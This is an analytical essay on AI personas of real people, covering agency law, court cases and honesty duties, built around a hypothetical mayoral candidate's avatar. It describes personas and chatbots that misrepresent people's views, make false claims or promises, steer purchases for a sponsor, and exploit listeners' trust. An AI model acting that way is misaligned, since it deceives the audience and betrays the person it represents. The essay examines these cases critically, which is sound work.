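# Whose interests an AI persona of a real person should serve

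## What an AI persona of a real person is and who has a stake in it

An AI persona of a real person is an AI system that speaks as that person, living or dead. Most run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, built a persona of himself and made it available to his more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). The podcast host Lenny Rachitsky has a persona called Lennybot, which holds about 100 conversations a day. Other personas speak as the dead. *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges* (Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby, 2025) mentions a man named Sun Kai who talks every day with an avatar of his late mother. Personas of the dead intended mainly for the bereaved are commonly called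 "griefbots".

A persona is "sanctioned" when the person it speaks as has permitted it or, after that person's death, when someone entitled to decide for them has. Permission doesn't settle what the persona should tell people when the truth is awkward for the person, or what should happen when a campaign, an employer or a family writes the instructions. What a persona "owes" anyone is shorthand for the obligations of the people who commission, build and run it, since a program has no duties.

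Researchers have not agreed on a name for these systems, and use "digital duplicate", "digital twin" and "clone". *Social Media Clones* (2025) treats clones as interactive agents that represent some aspects of a specific person and draw on that person's data. Nobody has built a copy of a whole person. *From AI SIM to AI twinning* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen, 2026) instead describes a spectrum that runs from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) uses its term more broadly, to include a model that a clinic consults to predict how a patient would react to a treatment, even if the model never speaks to anyone as the patient. Such predictive models raise their own problems, but they fall outside the subject of this report because they have no audience.

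### Deepfakes, avatar videos and assistants

In its guidelines on the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2026) applies the term "deepfake" to AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble existing people or things and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. This differs from the everyday meaning, which is a fabricated recording of someone who never agreed to it, usually meant to deceive. The legal test is objective and doesn't depend on consent or intent to deceive. The Commission's examples even include a realistic avatar of a company's chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. A persona with a cloned voice can therefore be a deepfake in European law even if the person agreed to it. A persona that only types cannot be one, because the definition leaves out text.

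Unlike a persona, an avatar video cannot take questions. The Straits Times reports that a marketing executive at the cloud storage company Wasabi used an AI avatar to address the Tokyo sales team in Japanese, and that the chief marketing officer "presented" to a board meeting the same way. The person such a video depicts can read the script and cut lines before anyone sees it. Nobody can approve a conversational persona's answers in advance, because nobody knows what it will be asked. The person can approve, at most, the material and instructions it uses to answer.

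People confuse personas most easily with assistants. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "personalized" agents, which are tools adapted to a user, from "personal" agents, which replicate the user's voice and reasoning in conversation. A scheduling bot that signs as a scheduling bot is an assistant, however closely it is adapted to its owner's habits. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that a growing number of US midterm campaigns, including that of the West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi, were using AI chatbots to text voters. Such a chatbot can be either an assistant or a persona, depending on whether it writes as "the campaign" or as the candidate.

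Some designs are deliberately borderline cases. *From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) proposes "twin agents" that give colleagues an absent worker's knowledge and perspective but never impersonate the worker or make commitments on their behalf. Colleagues may still lose sight of that distinction after a short conversation with an agent that reasons and phrases things like the worker.

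### How people build one

The simplest method is to put a long text, called the prompt, before every conversation with a general-purpose language model. The prompt contains instructions (whom to speak as, what to avoid) and a description of the person. Allaire used Claude and supplied his podcast interviews, his public writing and internal communications.

A prompt has limited room, and a person may have left millions of words, so builders add retrieval. Software searches the person's writings for passages relevant to the current conversation and adds them to the prompt before the model replies. Wellyanto and colleagues describe one such system. Its subject was the paper's lead author, who gathered 434,085 messages from 4,637 conversations on six platforms, dating from 2013 to 2024. He also took a personality test, described his own writing style and spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography.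 The software split the archive into chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each new chat message, it found the 50 chunks closest in meaning to the conversation and added them to the prompt. A full prompt was about 31,000 tokens long, including about 25,000 tokens of old messages. The underlying model, a now-obsolete version of Google's Gemini, had no special training on him. Each call to the model cost 3.9 cents.

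The alternative is fine-tuning, in which the builder continues the model's training on the person's own messages, so that habits of phrasing become part of the model itself. Wellyanto and colleagues report somewhat different results from the two earlier systems closest to theirs. In one, fine-tuning beat prompting. In the other, fine-tuning captured everyday chat style better, while retrieval did better on personal opinions and preferences. The difference between style and opinions matters because a persona can sound like someone and still get her opinions wrong.

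The builder can add a voice or a face as the last step. Delphi, a start-up, turns a customer's content and instructions into a chatbot that replies in text and speech. HeyGen and Synthesia make video avatars that copy a person's appearance. The language model still writes the words that the cloned voice speaks, so the voice makes an answer sound more like the person but doesn't make it a more accurate account of what the person thinks.

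Most of the disputes arise because whoever writes the prompt can put anything in it. The prompt in Wellyanto and colleagues' system included instructions to stay on topic and not invent biographical facts. A sponsor could just as easily add an instruction to recommend a product or avoid mentioning a scandal. Listeners can't see the prompt, and they would hear the result in the same voice as everything else.

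### The parties and what they want

Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* asks who controls the data behind a digital twin, what rights the copied individual keeps and what obligations developers have. Those questions cover the copied person and the companies, but the people who talk to the persona also have a stake, and so do some people who never talk to it.

The represented person, whom the persona speaks as, mostly wants to reach more people. Allaire cannot meet every employee. The executive coach Alisa Cohn points prospective clients who can't afford her fee to her AI double, and Greg Buzek, who runs a retail advisory firm, sells conversations with his for US$30 a month. But a persona can also damage the represented person's reputation by saying things they never said.

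The sponsor commissions the persona and sets its instructions. Allaire is his own sponsor. Harvard Business School, by contrast, uses AI versions of its professors in an online boot camp, where they advise students and listen to practice pitches. Another start-up, Sensay, plans to help companies keep an AI version of departing employees as a sort of consultant. The interests of the company and the former employee could soon diverge, because the company wants the know-how and the former employee may by then be working for a competitor.

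The provider is the company whose model or service runs the persona. Often there are two, a vendor such as Delphi and the maker of the underlying model. Vendors want subscribers. Model makers also want their models to follow rules about whom to obey. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists the company, the operators who build on its system and the end users as the model's "principals". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply, and OpenAI puts the platform first, then the developer, then the user. The represented person has no rank of her own in either scheme. She counts as the operator or developer if she writes the prompt, but if her employer writes it, her instructions carry no special weight, even though the model speaks as her.

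Audiences want different things in different settings, and sometimes they want the real person. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his AI double for student meetings. "That didn't go very well," he told the newspaper. "They actually want to meet me." People who do accept a persona generally want to learn something about the person from it, but they are poorly placed to judge its answers. Andersson and Elmqvist point out that when a colleague doubts a twin agent's answer, there are at least three possible explanations. The agent may have the person wrong, the colleague may not know what the person thinks, or the model may have malfunctioned, for instance by making something up or agreeing too readily. The colleague can't tell these apart from the outside. This argument comes from design discussions and not from an experiment, but it's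 hard to see how anyone could refute it without asking the person. If the persona has a sponsor, another possible explanation, which Andersson and Elmqvist do not list, is that somebody told it to answer that way.

The last group with a stake is the people the persona might talk about, who want privacy and would rather not have a machine characterise them in a friend's voice. *Who are you?* used its lead author's message archive to make a copy of him, but he had sent only 38.9 per cent of the messages. Most of the rest came from the 2,949 people he had written to, who had never agreed to supply material for the copy. He removed names, filtered out sensitive conversations by hand and destroyed the data at the end. A customer uploading an inbox to a commercial service may not take the same precautions.

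### What "serving the person" can mean

Serving the person a persona speaks as can mean several things. The persona might follow her instructions, advance her interests whether or not she has given instructions on the point, or tell the audience what she actually thinks.

Bonagiri and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which these interests diverge. Maya, a designer and team lead, has a digital twin that drafts her replies, gives design feedback and eventually attends low-priority meetings in her place. Her managers and clients like the faster responses. But the twin commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly.

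Suppose Maya had told the twin to keep projects moving and clients content. Then it followed her instructions, but it misrepresented her views, and her colleagues now believe she agreed to things she would have opposed. Whether it served her interests is less clear, since a softened objection may spare her a quarrel while an impossible deadline takes up several of her weekends. A persona can also represent someone's views accurately but act against their interests. For example, a persona with access to an executive's internal messages could tell an employee exactly what the executive privately thinks of the employee's project, even though nobody asked it to be so candid.

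Legal writing on AI agents tends to combine the first two meanings. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of that literature, describes an agent as someone who carries out a principal's instructions and also owes the principal loyalty. An AI agent may breach that loyalty by failing to act in the principal's best interest. An agent's job does not include reporting the principal's private opinions, and a lawyer who reported a client's to the other side would be in serious trouble. But many people who talk to a persona of someone do so to find out what that person thinks.

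### The clinic question

In an invented example, a candidate for mayor has approved an avatar that answers voters' questions as her. A voter asks the avatar whether the candidate will close the local clinic. Her public position is that the clinic's future is "under review", but according to a private memo in the avatar's instructions, she leans towards closing it. Her campaign manager has also added an instruction to reassure voters.

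The avatar could reply that the clinic is safe, which would satisfy the manager and perhaps win a vote but contradict the memo. It could repeat that the matter is under review, which is true but leaves out what the voter most wants to know. It could disclose that she leans towards closure, which would report her view but reveal a confidential document during a campaign. It could decline to answer and refer him to her office. A smoother reply would be that she knows how much the clinic means to families here. That could be entirely true, and the voter may well leave believing that the clinic will stay open.

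Several details complicate the choice. The candidate is only leaning toward closing the clinic and may change her mind. The instruction to reassure came from her manager, and it is unclear from the example whether she knows about it. A comforting answer would help her this month but could hurt her badly if she wins and closes the clinic and the voter has kept a screenshot. OpenAI's ranking would treat the campaign as the developer and the voter as the user, with the platform's own rules above both, but it would not settle whether the manager speaks for her.

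What should the avatar reply, and whose interests should decide it? One view is that the avatar is the candidate's agent, like a press secretary, and should keep to what she has authorised and look after her interests. Another puts honesty to the voter ahead of anything the candidate or her staff want, so the avatar may withhold information but may not leave the voter with a false belief. A third is that a persona owes everyone an accurate portrait, so the avatar should answer as the candidate herself would, whoever benefits. A fourth is that no party always comes first, as in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (2026), which weighs harm and proportionality in each setting. On this fourth view, some personas should not run at all.

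## The view that the persona is the represented person's agent

The agency view holds that an AI persona should act for the person it represents, as a lawyer does when negotiating for a client or a press secretary does when briefing reporters. It should follow the represented person's instructions, look after her interests and keep her secrets. The people who talk to it should understand that it works for her and not expect it to be neutral.

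The persona relies on the represented person's name, voice and past words, and when it says something foolish, that person's reputation suffers most of the damage. Few candidates would approve an avatar that shared their private doubts with every voter who asked. Without some assurance of loyalty, the people most worth talking to would keep their personas offline or give them only press releases, and audiences would be worse off too. In a Tech Policy Press commentary, Mark Fenwick and Paul Jurcys call a digital twin "an extension of you" and conclude that the person it represents should have the final say over its use, transfer and deletion.

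A duty of loyalty would also protect her from everyone else who can write to the prompt. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of a shopping agent whose user wants a phonograph for under $450. The agent buys one for $350, although another vendor sells the same model for $300, because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive shop. The user got what she asked for, so she has no reason to suspect anything. A persona vendor could do much the same to an executive coach by having her double recommend a partner's software in her voice. Developers usually train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Desai and Riedl want them to add loyalty.

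The represented person takes on responsibility in exchange. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that whoever chooses to act through an agent should bear the foreseeable costs of that choice as well as enjoy the benefits. A candidate who uses an avatar to reach ten thousand voters should therefore answer for what it tells them. Desai and Riedl similarly argue that outsiders could never rely on an agent in trade if principals could keep the good bargains their agents made and disown the bad ones.

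### The rules between principal and agent

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is the standard American summary of agency law. US courts rely on it heavily, though it isn't a statute, and other common-law countries have similar doctrines. Under section 1.01, agency arises when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent agrees to do so.

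For personas, the important word is "control". DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, discusses *Batzel v. Smith*, in which a company had sponsored a website operator for $8,000. The judges agreed that the sponsor wasn't liable for what the operator published, because the sponsorship agreement gave the sponsor no right to control the content. Similar reasoning applies to a professor who lets her university build an AI version of her but has no say in its instructions. She has consented to it and may earn money from it, but under the legal definition it acts for the university, if for anyone, and not for her.

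An agent also needs authority. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or shown to it. Instructions never cover everything, so some of this authority is implied. Desai and Riedl imagine a manager who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m. and says only that it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, though the postal service would have charged $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, since a reasonable person in that position would have thought that speed mattered more than price. A persona constantly relies on implied authority, because people ask it things that its instructions didn't anticipate.

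Under the doctrine of apparent authority in section 2.03, an agent can bind the principal even against her private orders if an outsider reasonably believed that the agent had authority and the belief traces back to something the principal said or did. DeMott describes two cases that help show the doctrine's limits. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a man used a company email address to order scrap railcars and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36, which bounced. The seller sued the company and lost. An email address shows only that its user has some connection with a company, and the court pointed out that if it were enough to give authority, the night watchman could sign the same contracts as the president. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, the Edison company had an agent hire singers for recitals that would show off its records, and privately limited him to offering payment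 out of each recital's revenue. He instead offered unconditional fees, which were normal in the trade. The singers could rely on his offer because nothing about his position suggested such an unusual restriction.

A persona on a candidate's own website, introduced as the place to ask her anything, looks much more like Edison's agent than like the man with the email address. She has put it where visitors expect to hear her positions, and a secret limit in its prompt doesn't change what they can reasonably believe. (Nobody could reasonably believe that it may sell her house.)

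Section 8.01 of the Restatement requires the agent to be loyal to the principal in everything connected with their relationship. Section 8.05 forbids the agent to use or pass on the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's. Under section 8.09, the agent must stay within its actual authority and obey all lawful instructions from the principal "and persons designated by the principal". The principal can waive some of this protection. For example, the coach's double could recommend the partner's software without breaching its duty of loyalty if the coach knew all the material facts, including the commission, and agreed.

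Section 8.11 adds a duty to give the principal information that she would want or that matters to the agent's work. Software may do this better than people. Desai and Riedl note that a human agent can easily withhold information, whereas developers can build a program to report back and limit its ability to deviate from that instruction. An avatar that has received the same anxious question from 300 voters could send the candidate a tally that evening.

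Actual authority also ends, under section 3.09 of the Restatement, when circumstances have changed so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. This is a real risk for a persona that still relies on last year's memos. Under section 3.07, the principal's death ends actual authority once the agent has notice of it, although apparent authority lasts as long as outsiders can reasonably believe that the agent still has power to act. So if an estate has a right to keep a persona running, that right must come from something other than the agency the represented person set up in her lifetime.

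### Keeping a secret and telling a lie

An agent's duty of loyalty does not permit her to defraud outsiders. Under section 7.01, an agent who commits a tort (a civil wrong such as fraud) is personally liable to the victim, even when acting for a principal. Section 7.08 makes the principal liable too if the agent commits the tort while communicating on the principal's behalf with apparent authority. A principal's order to deceive therefore doesn't relieve the agent of liability, and the victim can sue both.

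Lawyers work under a more specific rule, the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1. According to Hendlin's *The New Rule 4.1*, every state had some version of it once California's took effect in November 2018. Under Washington Courts' *RPC 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (1985), a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. A lawyer must also disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the rule on client confidentiality forbids disclosure. That exception applies only to the duty to disclose, so it does not excuse a false statement made to protect a secret.

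A lawyer may not lie about any material fact. Under the comment on the rule, lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts to the other side, but misleading half-truths count as misrepresentation. A lawyer who is selling a business for a client can refuse to discuss lawsuits against it. She can't reply that nobody has sued the business this year if three customers sued it last year and the cases are still running. According to the comment in the Maine Rules of Professional Conduct, a lawyer who finds that a client is using her services for fraud may have to withdraw, disown her earlier statements and, in extreme cases, reveal the facts. A persona can't resign, but the people who run it can take it offline and tell its audience which answers were wrong.

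Lawyers do have some latitude to bluff. Todd, writing for the D.C. Bar, cites an ABA opinion that a party's negotiating goals and willingness to compromise are ordinarily not "material facts", because nobody in a negotiation would be expected to rely on statements about them. A sponsor might claim the same latitude for a candidate's intentions, but the comparison is poor because a buyer who hears that the seller won't take less than a million knows the seller is bargaining, while a voter who asks about a policy isn't bargaining and has few other ways to find out. Many voters do discount what politicians tell them, but a campaign that relied on this would have to argue that nobody should believe its avatar.

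Researchers have begun to turn these duties into tests. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that bargain on a user's behalf, treats revealing the user's sensitive facts or bargaining limit as a breach of confidentiality, and making false factual claims for the user as a breach of candour. Its main measure, "faithful success", requires the right outcome and no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality, but it doesn't require candour. An agent could therefore mislead the other side and still score as a faithful success, so a campaign shouldn't take a good score on this measure as evidence that its avatar is honest with voters.

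A persona also has less latitude than a human spokesperson because it speaks in the first person. A press secretary can say that the candidate's position is "under review" without vouching for what the candidate privately thinks, and a careful campaign may withhold certain memos so that the secretary can say this honestly. An avatar that says "I haven't formed a view" makes a claim about the candidate's mind. If the candidate has formed a view, that claim is false, even if the avatar is regarded as merely her representative.

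### Software cannot be an agent in law

The obvious objection to this view is that a persona isn't legally an agent. DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter (chief drafter), explains that principal and agent must both be persons, able to hold rights and owe obligations, so a computer program can be neither. It is an "instrumentality" of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. The commentary to section 1.04 takes the same position. Recent AI hasn't changed this, and *Operational Agency* (2026) describes AI under current law as property that bears no duties and incurs no direct liability.

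Treating a persona as a tool rather than an agent helps the people who deal with it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that principals who want to escape liability typically argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. An employer can also avoid liability for a tort that an employee committed on a "frolic", meaning a personal detour from the job. DeMott rejects the analogy between a frolic and a program's malfunction. Agency law treats the malfunction like that of any other tool, so the user bears the consequences even if they could not have foreseen it.

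Air Canada tried a version of the escape argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that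 the airline was responsible for everything on the website.

Rivers decided the case on the basis of negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, the statement was misleading, the airline had been careless in making it, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Rivers never had to decide whether the chatbot was an agent or what authority it had. *Moffatt* is a modest precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and the airline didn't explain its main argument, though it's hard to see what explanation would have helped.

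A German case is closer to personas because the chatbot made false statements about real people. Two doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick run a company called Aesthetify, whose chatbot described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They hold no specialist qualification, and according to the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company's website had never said they did. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making the false claims, according to Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*. The company had already corrected the chatbot and admitted the error, as Härting's *A Chatbot Gone Astray* recounts, but it had refused to sign a formal undertaking. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. The court gave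 permission to appeal, and the judgment was not yet final in June.

Not every such claim succeeds. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, describes a chatbot that gave a user named Liang the wrong location for a university campus, insisted it was right, and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued in the Hangzhou Internet Court and lost. The court held that an AI cannot form the intention that a binding promise requires, and that the developer had given adequate warnings about errors. The ruling can be reconciled with *Moffatt*. Nobody could sensibly think that the developer had staked 100,000 yuan on the location of a campus, whereas Air Canada had put its chatbot on its own site to answer questions about its own fares. The sponsor of a sanctioned persona is in Air Canada's position, or a worse one, because it invites people to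 treat the persona's answers as coming from a particular person.

US courts have said little about this so far. On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on an AI assistant that shops on Amazon for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the user, not the assistant, "accesses" the site under the federal computer-fraud statute. The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, quotes the court's remark that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. The ruling left tort claims open, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). California has gone further with a statute, AB 316, which DLA Piper summarises as barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused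 the harm autonomously.

If the user of the tool is responsible, we need to know who counts as the user of a persona. The voter types the question, but the campaign chose the face, the voice and the instructions, and the answer is the campaign's message, so the campaign is the user for most purposes. The case is different when a prankster spends an hour coaxing an avatar into an absurd pledge, because he can't claim that he reasonably believed the pledge.

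Some writers would rather change the law to make programs agents. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that this would protect both the people who employ sophisticated programs and the people who deal with them, since courts could draw on a large body of settled rules. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* also records a proposal for "law-following" AIs, which would refuse illegal orders even from their principals. Desai and Riedl oppose legal status for software. They argue that the more independence the law ascribes to software, the more companies will try to limit their own liability by blaming it, as Air Canada did. This seems right for personas, because a persona owns nothing, so a customer with a claim against the persona alone could not recover any money. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) uses the word "agent" but also places liability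 on whoever deploys the system.

The tool doctrine protects the represented person less than it protects the audience. Under it, a persona owes her no more loyalty than a typewriter would, and she cannot sue it for leaking her secrets or favouring the vendor's partners. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the duty of loyalty to AI agents, but the penalties that discipline a human agent do not deter software. Desai and Riedl instead propose using agency law as a specification, a list of harms that engineers should design against and test for. They also point out that under OpenAI's ranking of instructions, a model is in effect the agent of whoever deploys it. If someone else deploys the persona, the represented person has to rely on the duties of the people involved. Her campaign manager can owe her all of an agent's duties in the Restatement, while a vendor may owe her little beyond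 its terms of service.

### What the candidate's avatar may tell the voter

In the clinic example, the avatar's prompt contains both the candidate's private memo and her manager's instruction to reassure people. On the agency view, the avatar may tell the voter that the clinic's future is under review. The candidate has authorised that answer, and it is true, since she is leaning towards closure but hasn't decided. The avatar must not tell him that the clinic is safe or that she has no leaning, because both statements are false and the confidentiality of the memo doesn't excuse them.

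The avatar may keep the memo confidential, and section 8.05 would forbid a human agent to disclose it for the voter's benefit. If the voter asks which way she leans, the avatar can reply that it doesn't discuss internal deliberations. That reply protects her only if the avatar gives it whether or not a rumour is true. If it denies false rumours and declines to comment only on true ones, its refusals will confirm the true ones, and reporters know to look for that pattern.

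The safest course is to leave the memo out of the prompt. This protects the secret, but it doesn't permit anyone to mislead. If the manager removes the memo so that the avatar can assure voters that no closure is expected, the manager is using the avatar to deceive them. Rule 4.1 prohibits *knowingly* false statements, and when a program makes the statement, the knowledge that counts is that of the people who set it up.

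The smooth reply, that she knows how much the clinic means to families here, works as an answer only because the voter will take it as a "no". A lawyer who used it that way would be telling a half-truth or something close to it. The reply becomes acceptable if the avatar adds that closure is one of the options under review.

Even then the voter doesn't learn which way the candidate leans. A defender of the agency view would reply that a press secretary would have told him no more, and that he is free to vote for someone more forthcoming. That reply is reasonable as long as he knows what he is talking to, but agency law doesn't ensure that he does. Its disclosure rules deal with agents who hide their principals, while a persona that passes for the candidate hides that there is an agent at all. Desai and Riedl confirm that nothing in agency law requires anyone to disclose an AI agent.

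The manager's instruction carries weight under section 8.09 if the candidate has designated the manager to give instructions, as most candidates would. But the manager's power comes from the candidate, so if she has told the avatar's operators to say "under review" and nothing more, her order prevails. If she has said nothing, the question, as with the FedEx parcel, is what the manager could reasonably think she wanted. That certainly includes a warm tone, but hardly a promise to save a clinic that her own memo leans towards closing. The manager should also tell her about the instruction, because the manager has a duty to pass on facts that she would want to know. A model may receive both orders as text in one prompt with no sign of who wrote which, so the campaign would have to control who can edit the prompt and keep a record of the changes.

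The word "lawful" in section 8.09 gives voters limited protection, because many lies to voters are legal. An avatar that refused only unlawful instructions could still be told to deceive them. A stricter standard would have to come from professional ethics. A campaign that takes the comparison with lawyers seriously could adopt their Rule 4.1 for its avatar now.

Suppose the avatar tells him "I will keep the clinic open" anyway. It had no actual authority to promise that. He could reasonably believe it spoke for her, and his belief comes from her decision to put it in front of voters, so most of the elements of apparent authority are present. But apparent authority concerns a principal's *legal* relations, and courts don't generally treat campaign promises as contracts. She could win, close the clinic and owe him nothing. He would also struggle to show misrepresentation, because *Moffatt*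 rested on the duty a business owes its customer and on a financial loss. If the avatar had instead promised to refund his donation if the clinic closed, the campaign might well have to pay, because that promise is about money and was made through a channel the campaign set up for supporters.

She still can't treat the promise as a stranger's mistake. Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, a person in an ordinary transaction can be liable if she knows that others may act on a false belief that someone is dealing on her behalf and she doesn't take reasonable steps to correct it. A campaign that finds the promise in its logs should similarly correct it by writing to him and everyone else who received the same answer before they vote.

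## The view that honesty to the audience comes first

Agency law does not stop an avatar from passing for the candidate, and a campaign can legally tell voters many lies. Some people conclude that the audience should come first. On their view, a persona may keep the represented person's secrets and argue her case, but it may not mislead the people who talk to it, even when her interests depend on doing so.

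The argument starts with the listener. A voter chatting with a candidate's avatar can be wrong about whether a person is typing, whether the answer matches what the candidate thinks, and whether somebody else paid for it. He usually can't call the candidate to check. When a politician gives a television interview, rivals and reporters hear the same answer as the voter and can challenge it. In a chat with an avatar, the voter may be the only person who sees the answer, and the next voter may get a different one.

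A persona also starts with trust that it hasn't earned. Someone who has listened to Lenny Rachitsky's podcast for years has some grounds for taking his advice. Lennybot gets that trust from its first message, whether or not its advice is any good. People would probably be more sceptical of the same words from an unnamed chatbot, which is a large part of why sponsors want the name. A sponsor who uses a real person's reputation to make people listen can hardly complain if they expect the answers to be that person's. Worries of this kind led the philosopher Daniel Dennett to call for a ban on "counterfeit people", but they can also support the milder step of placing duties on whoever runs a persona.

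### Four duties to an audience

From weakest to strongest, those duties are to disclose that the persona is an AI (a label on the screen could be enough), to assert nothing false, not to exploit the listener's trust, and to look after the listener's welfare as a doctor would a patient's.

Disclosure is the easiest requirement to defend because an honest sponsor loses little by it. If a persona works only as long as people take it for the real person, the sponsor benefits from their mistake. Lou Shipley's students at Harvard Business School were able to turn down an AI double because they knew that was what they were being offered.

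Disclosure doesn't make the answers true. A voter who knows he is talking to software still takes what it tells him as a report of the candidate's position, because he asked in order to learn that position, and he is no better able to check the answer than before. So the reasons for disclosure also support a duty to assert nothing false, at least about the person's views, her record and anything else he might act on.

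A persona can exploit someone without lying. Suppose a client tells an executive coach's double that he has just lost his job and can't sleep, and the double responds by mentioning the coach's most expensive programme. Even if everything the double says about the programme is accurate, this is wrong because the client confided in what he took to be a stand-in for someone he trusts, and the sponsor used that confidence to sell to him.

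Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has the best-known account of this kind of wrong. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), he explains that fiduciaries such as doctors and lawyers owe their clients special duties because clients have to trust them with sensitive information and can't easily judge their work. Balkin argues that many online companies are in a similar position, since they invite their users' trust and know far more about their users than their users know about them. He would give these companies duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor's. A company could still make money from its users' data, but it couldn't encourage people to trust it and then use what they disclosed against them. Balkin's description fits a persona at least as well as a search engine, since people will tell a persona things they would otherwise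 tell only the real person.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and can't also be loyal to users whose interests conflict with the business. A campaign has the same problem, because its staff work for the candidate. I think this objection rules out full loyalty to the audience but not a ban on exploiting them, since a lawyer owes loyalty only to her client and still may not cheat the other side.

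A general duty to look after the listener's welfare is much harder to establish. A candidate's avatar that put a voter's welfare first might have to recommend the opponent because the opponent's health policy suits the voter better, and nobody expects that of a politician. A doctor owes her patients care because she has taken them on. A sponsor takes on a similar duty only when it invites people to depend on the persona for guidance or comfort, as with a therapist's double or a griefbot. Some duties of welfare apply to everyone, however. If a voter tells the avatar that he intends to kill himself, it should direct him to emergency help, regardless of what the campaign wants it to discuss.

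### What "I" means when a persona uses it

Personas seem to break the rule against false assertion constantly. For example, a singer's persona, clearly labelled as an AI, tells a fan "I remember that day" about a concert, but the software wasn't there and has no memory of it.

Philosophers who define lying usually try not to count actors as liars. In *What Is Lying?* (2009), Don Fallis proposes that you lie when you state something you believe is false and believe that a norm against doing so applies to the conversation. An actor who announces on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark isn't lying, because he knows the norm doesn't apply there. When a persona says "I", its statement is also a performance if the fan and the people behind the persona both understand that the word refers to the singer.

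But a performance can contain sincere claims. A museum guide dressed as a soldier of 1863 might tell visitors, "We lost two hundred men on that hill." The visitors don't believe that the guide was there, but they do believe the number, and he expects them to. If he made it up, the uniform doesn't excuse him, because the pretence covers only who is speaking, and the rest of the sentence can still be judged true or false.

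A rough test for a persona's statements is therefore whether they remain true when "I" is replaced with the person's name. "I remember that day" becomes "She remembers that day", which is fine if the singer has described the day in an interview. If the model invented the memory because the fan seemed to want one, the fan now has a false belief about her life. Perhaps nobody lied to him, since no human knew the claim was false. The duty to assert nothing false must then include some care in building the persona, such as making it admit when it has no record. Wellyanto and colleagues' instruction not to invent biographical facts was a step in that direction.

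Some things a persona says are false when restated in the third person about the real person. When a singer's persona tells a fan "I'm so glad you came back", the restatement is that the singer is glad, but she doesn't know the fan exists. For most adults this is a pleasantry, like a recorded voice thanking them for holding, but it stops being one when the fan starts to arrange his evenings around it. "I've missed you" from a persona of someone's late mother is worse, because it attributes a present feeling to a person who no longer has any.

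### When the convention fails

All this depends on both sides understanding the convention, which the sponsor has usually set up alone. A fan who asks a chatbot to play a detective has chosen the role-play, but a voter who comes across a persona on a candidate's website has not, and may think he is getting official information.

Young children may not understand the convention, and older ones may understand it and still be swayed. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from adults'. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, models should refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with teenagers under those principles. The principles concern roleplay in general, but a persona of a celebrity the teenager already adores is a fairly strong case of it.

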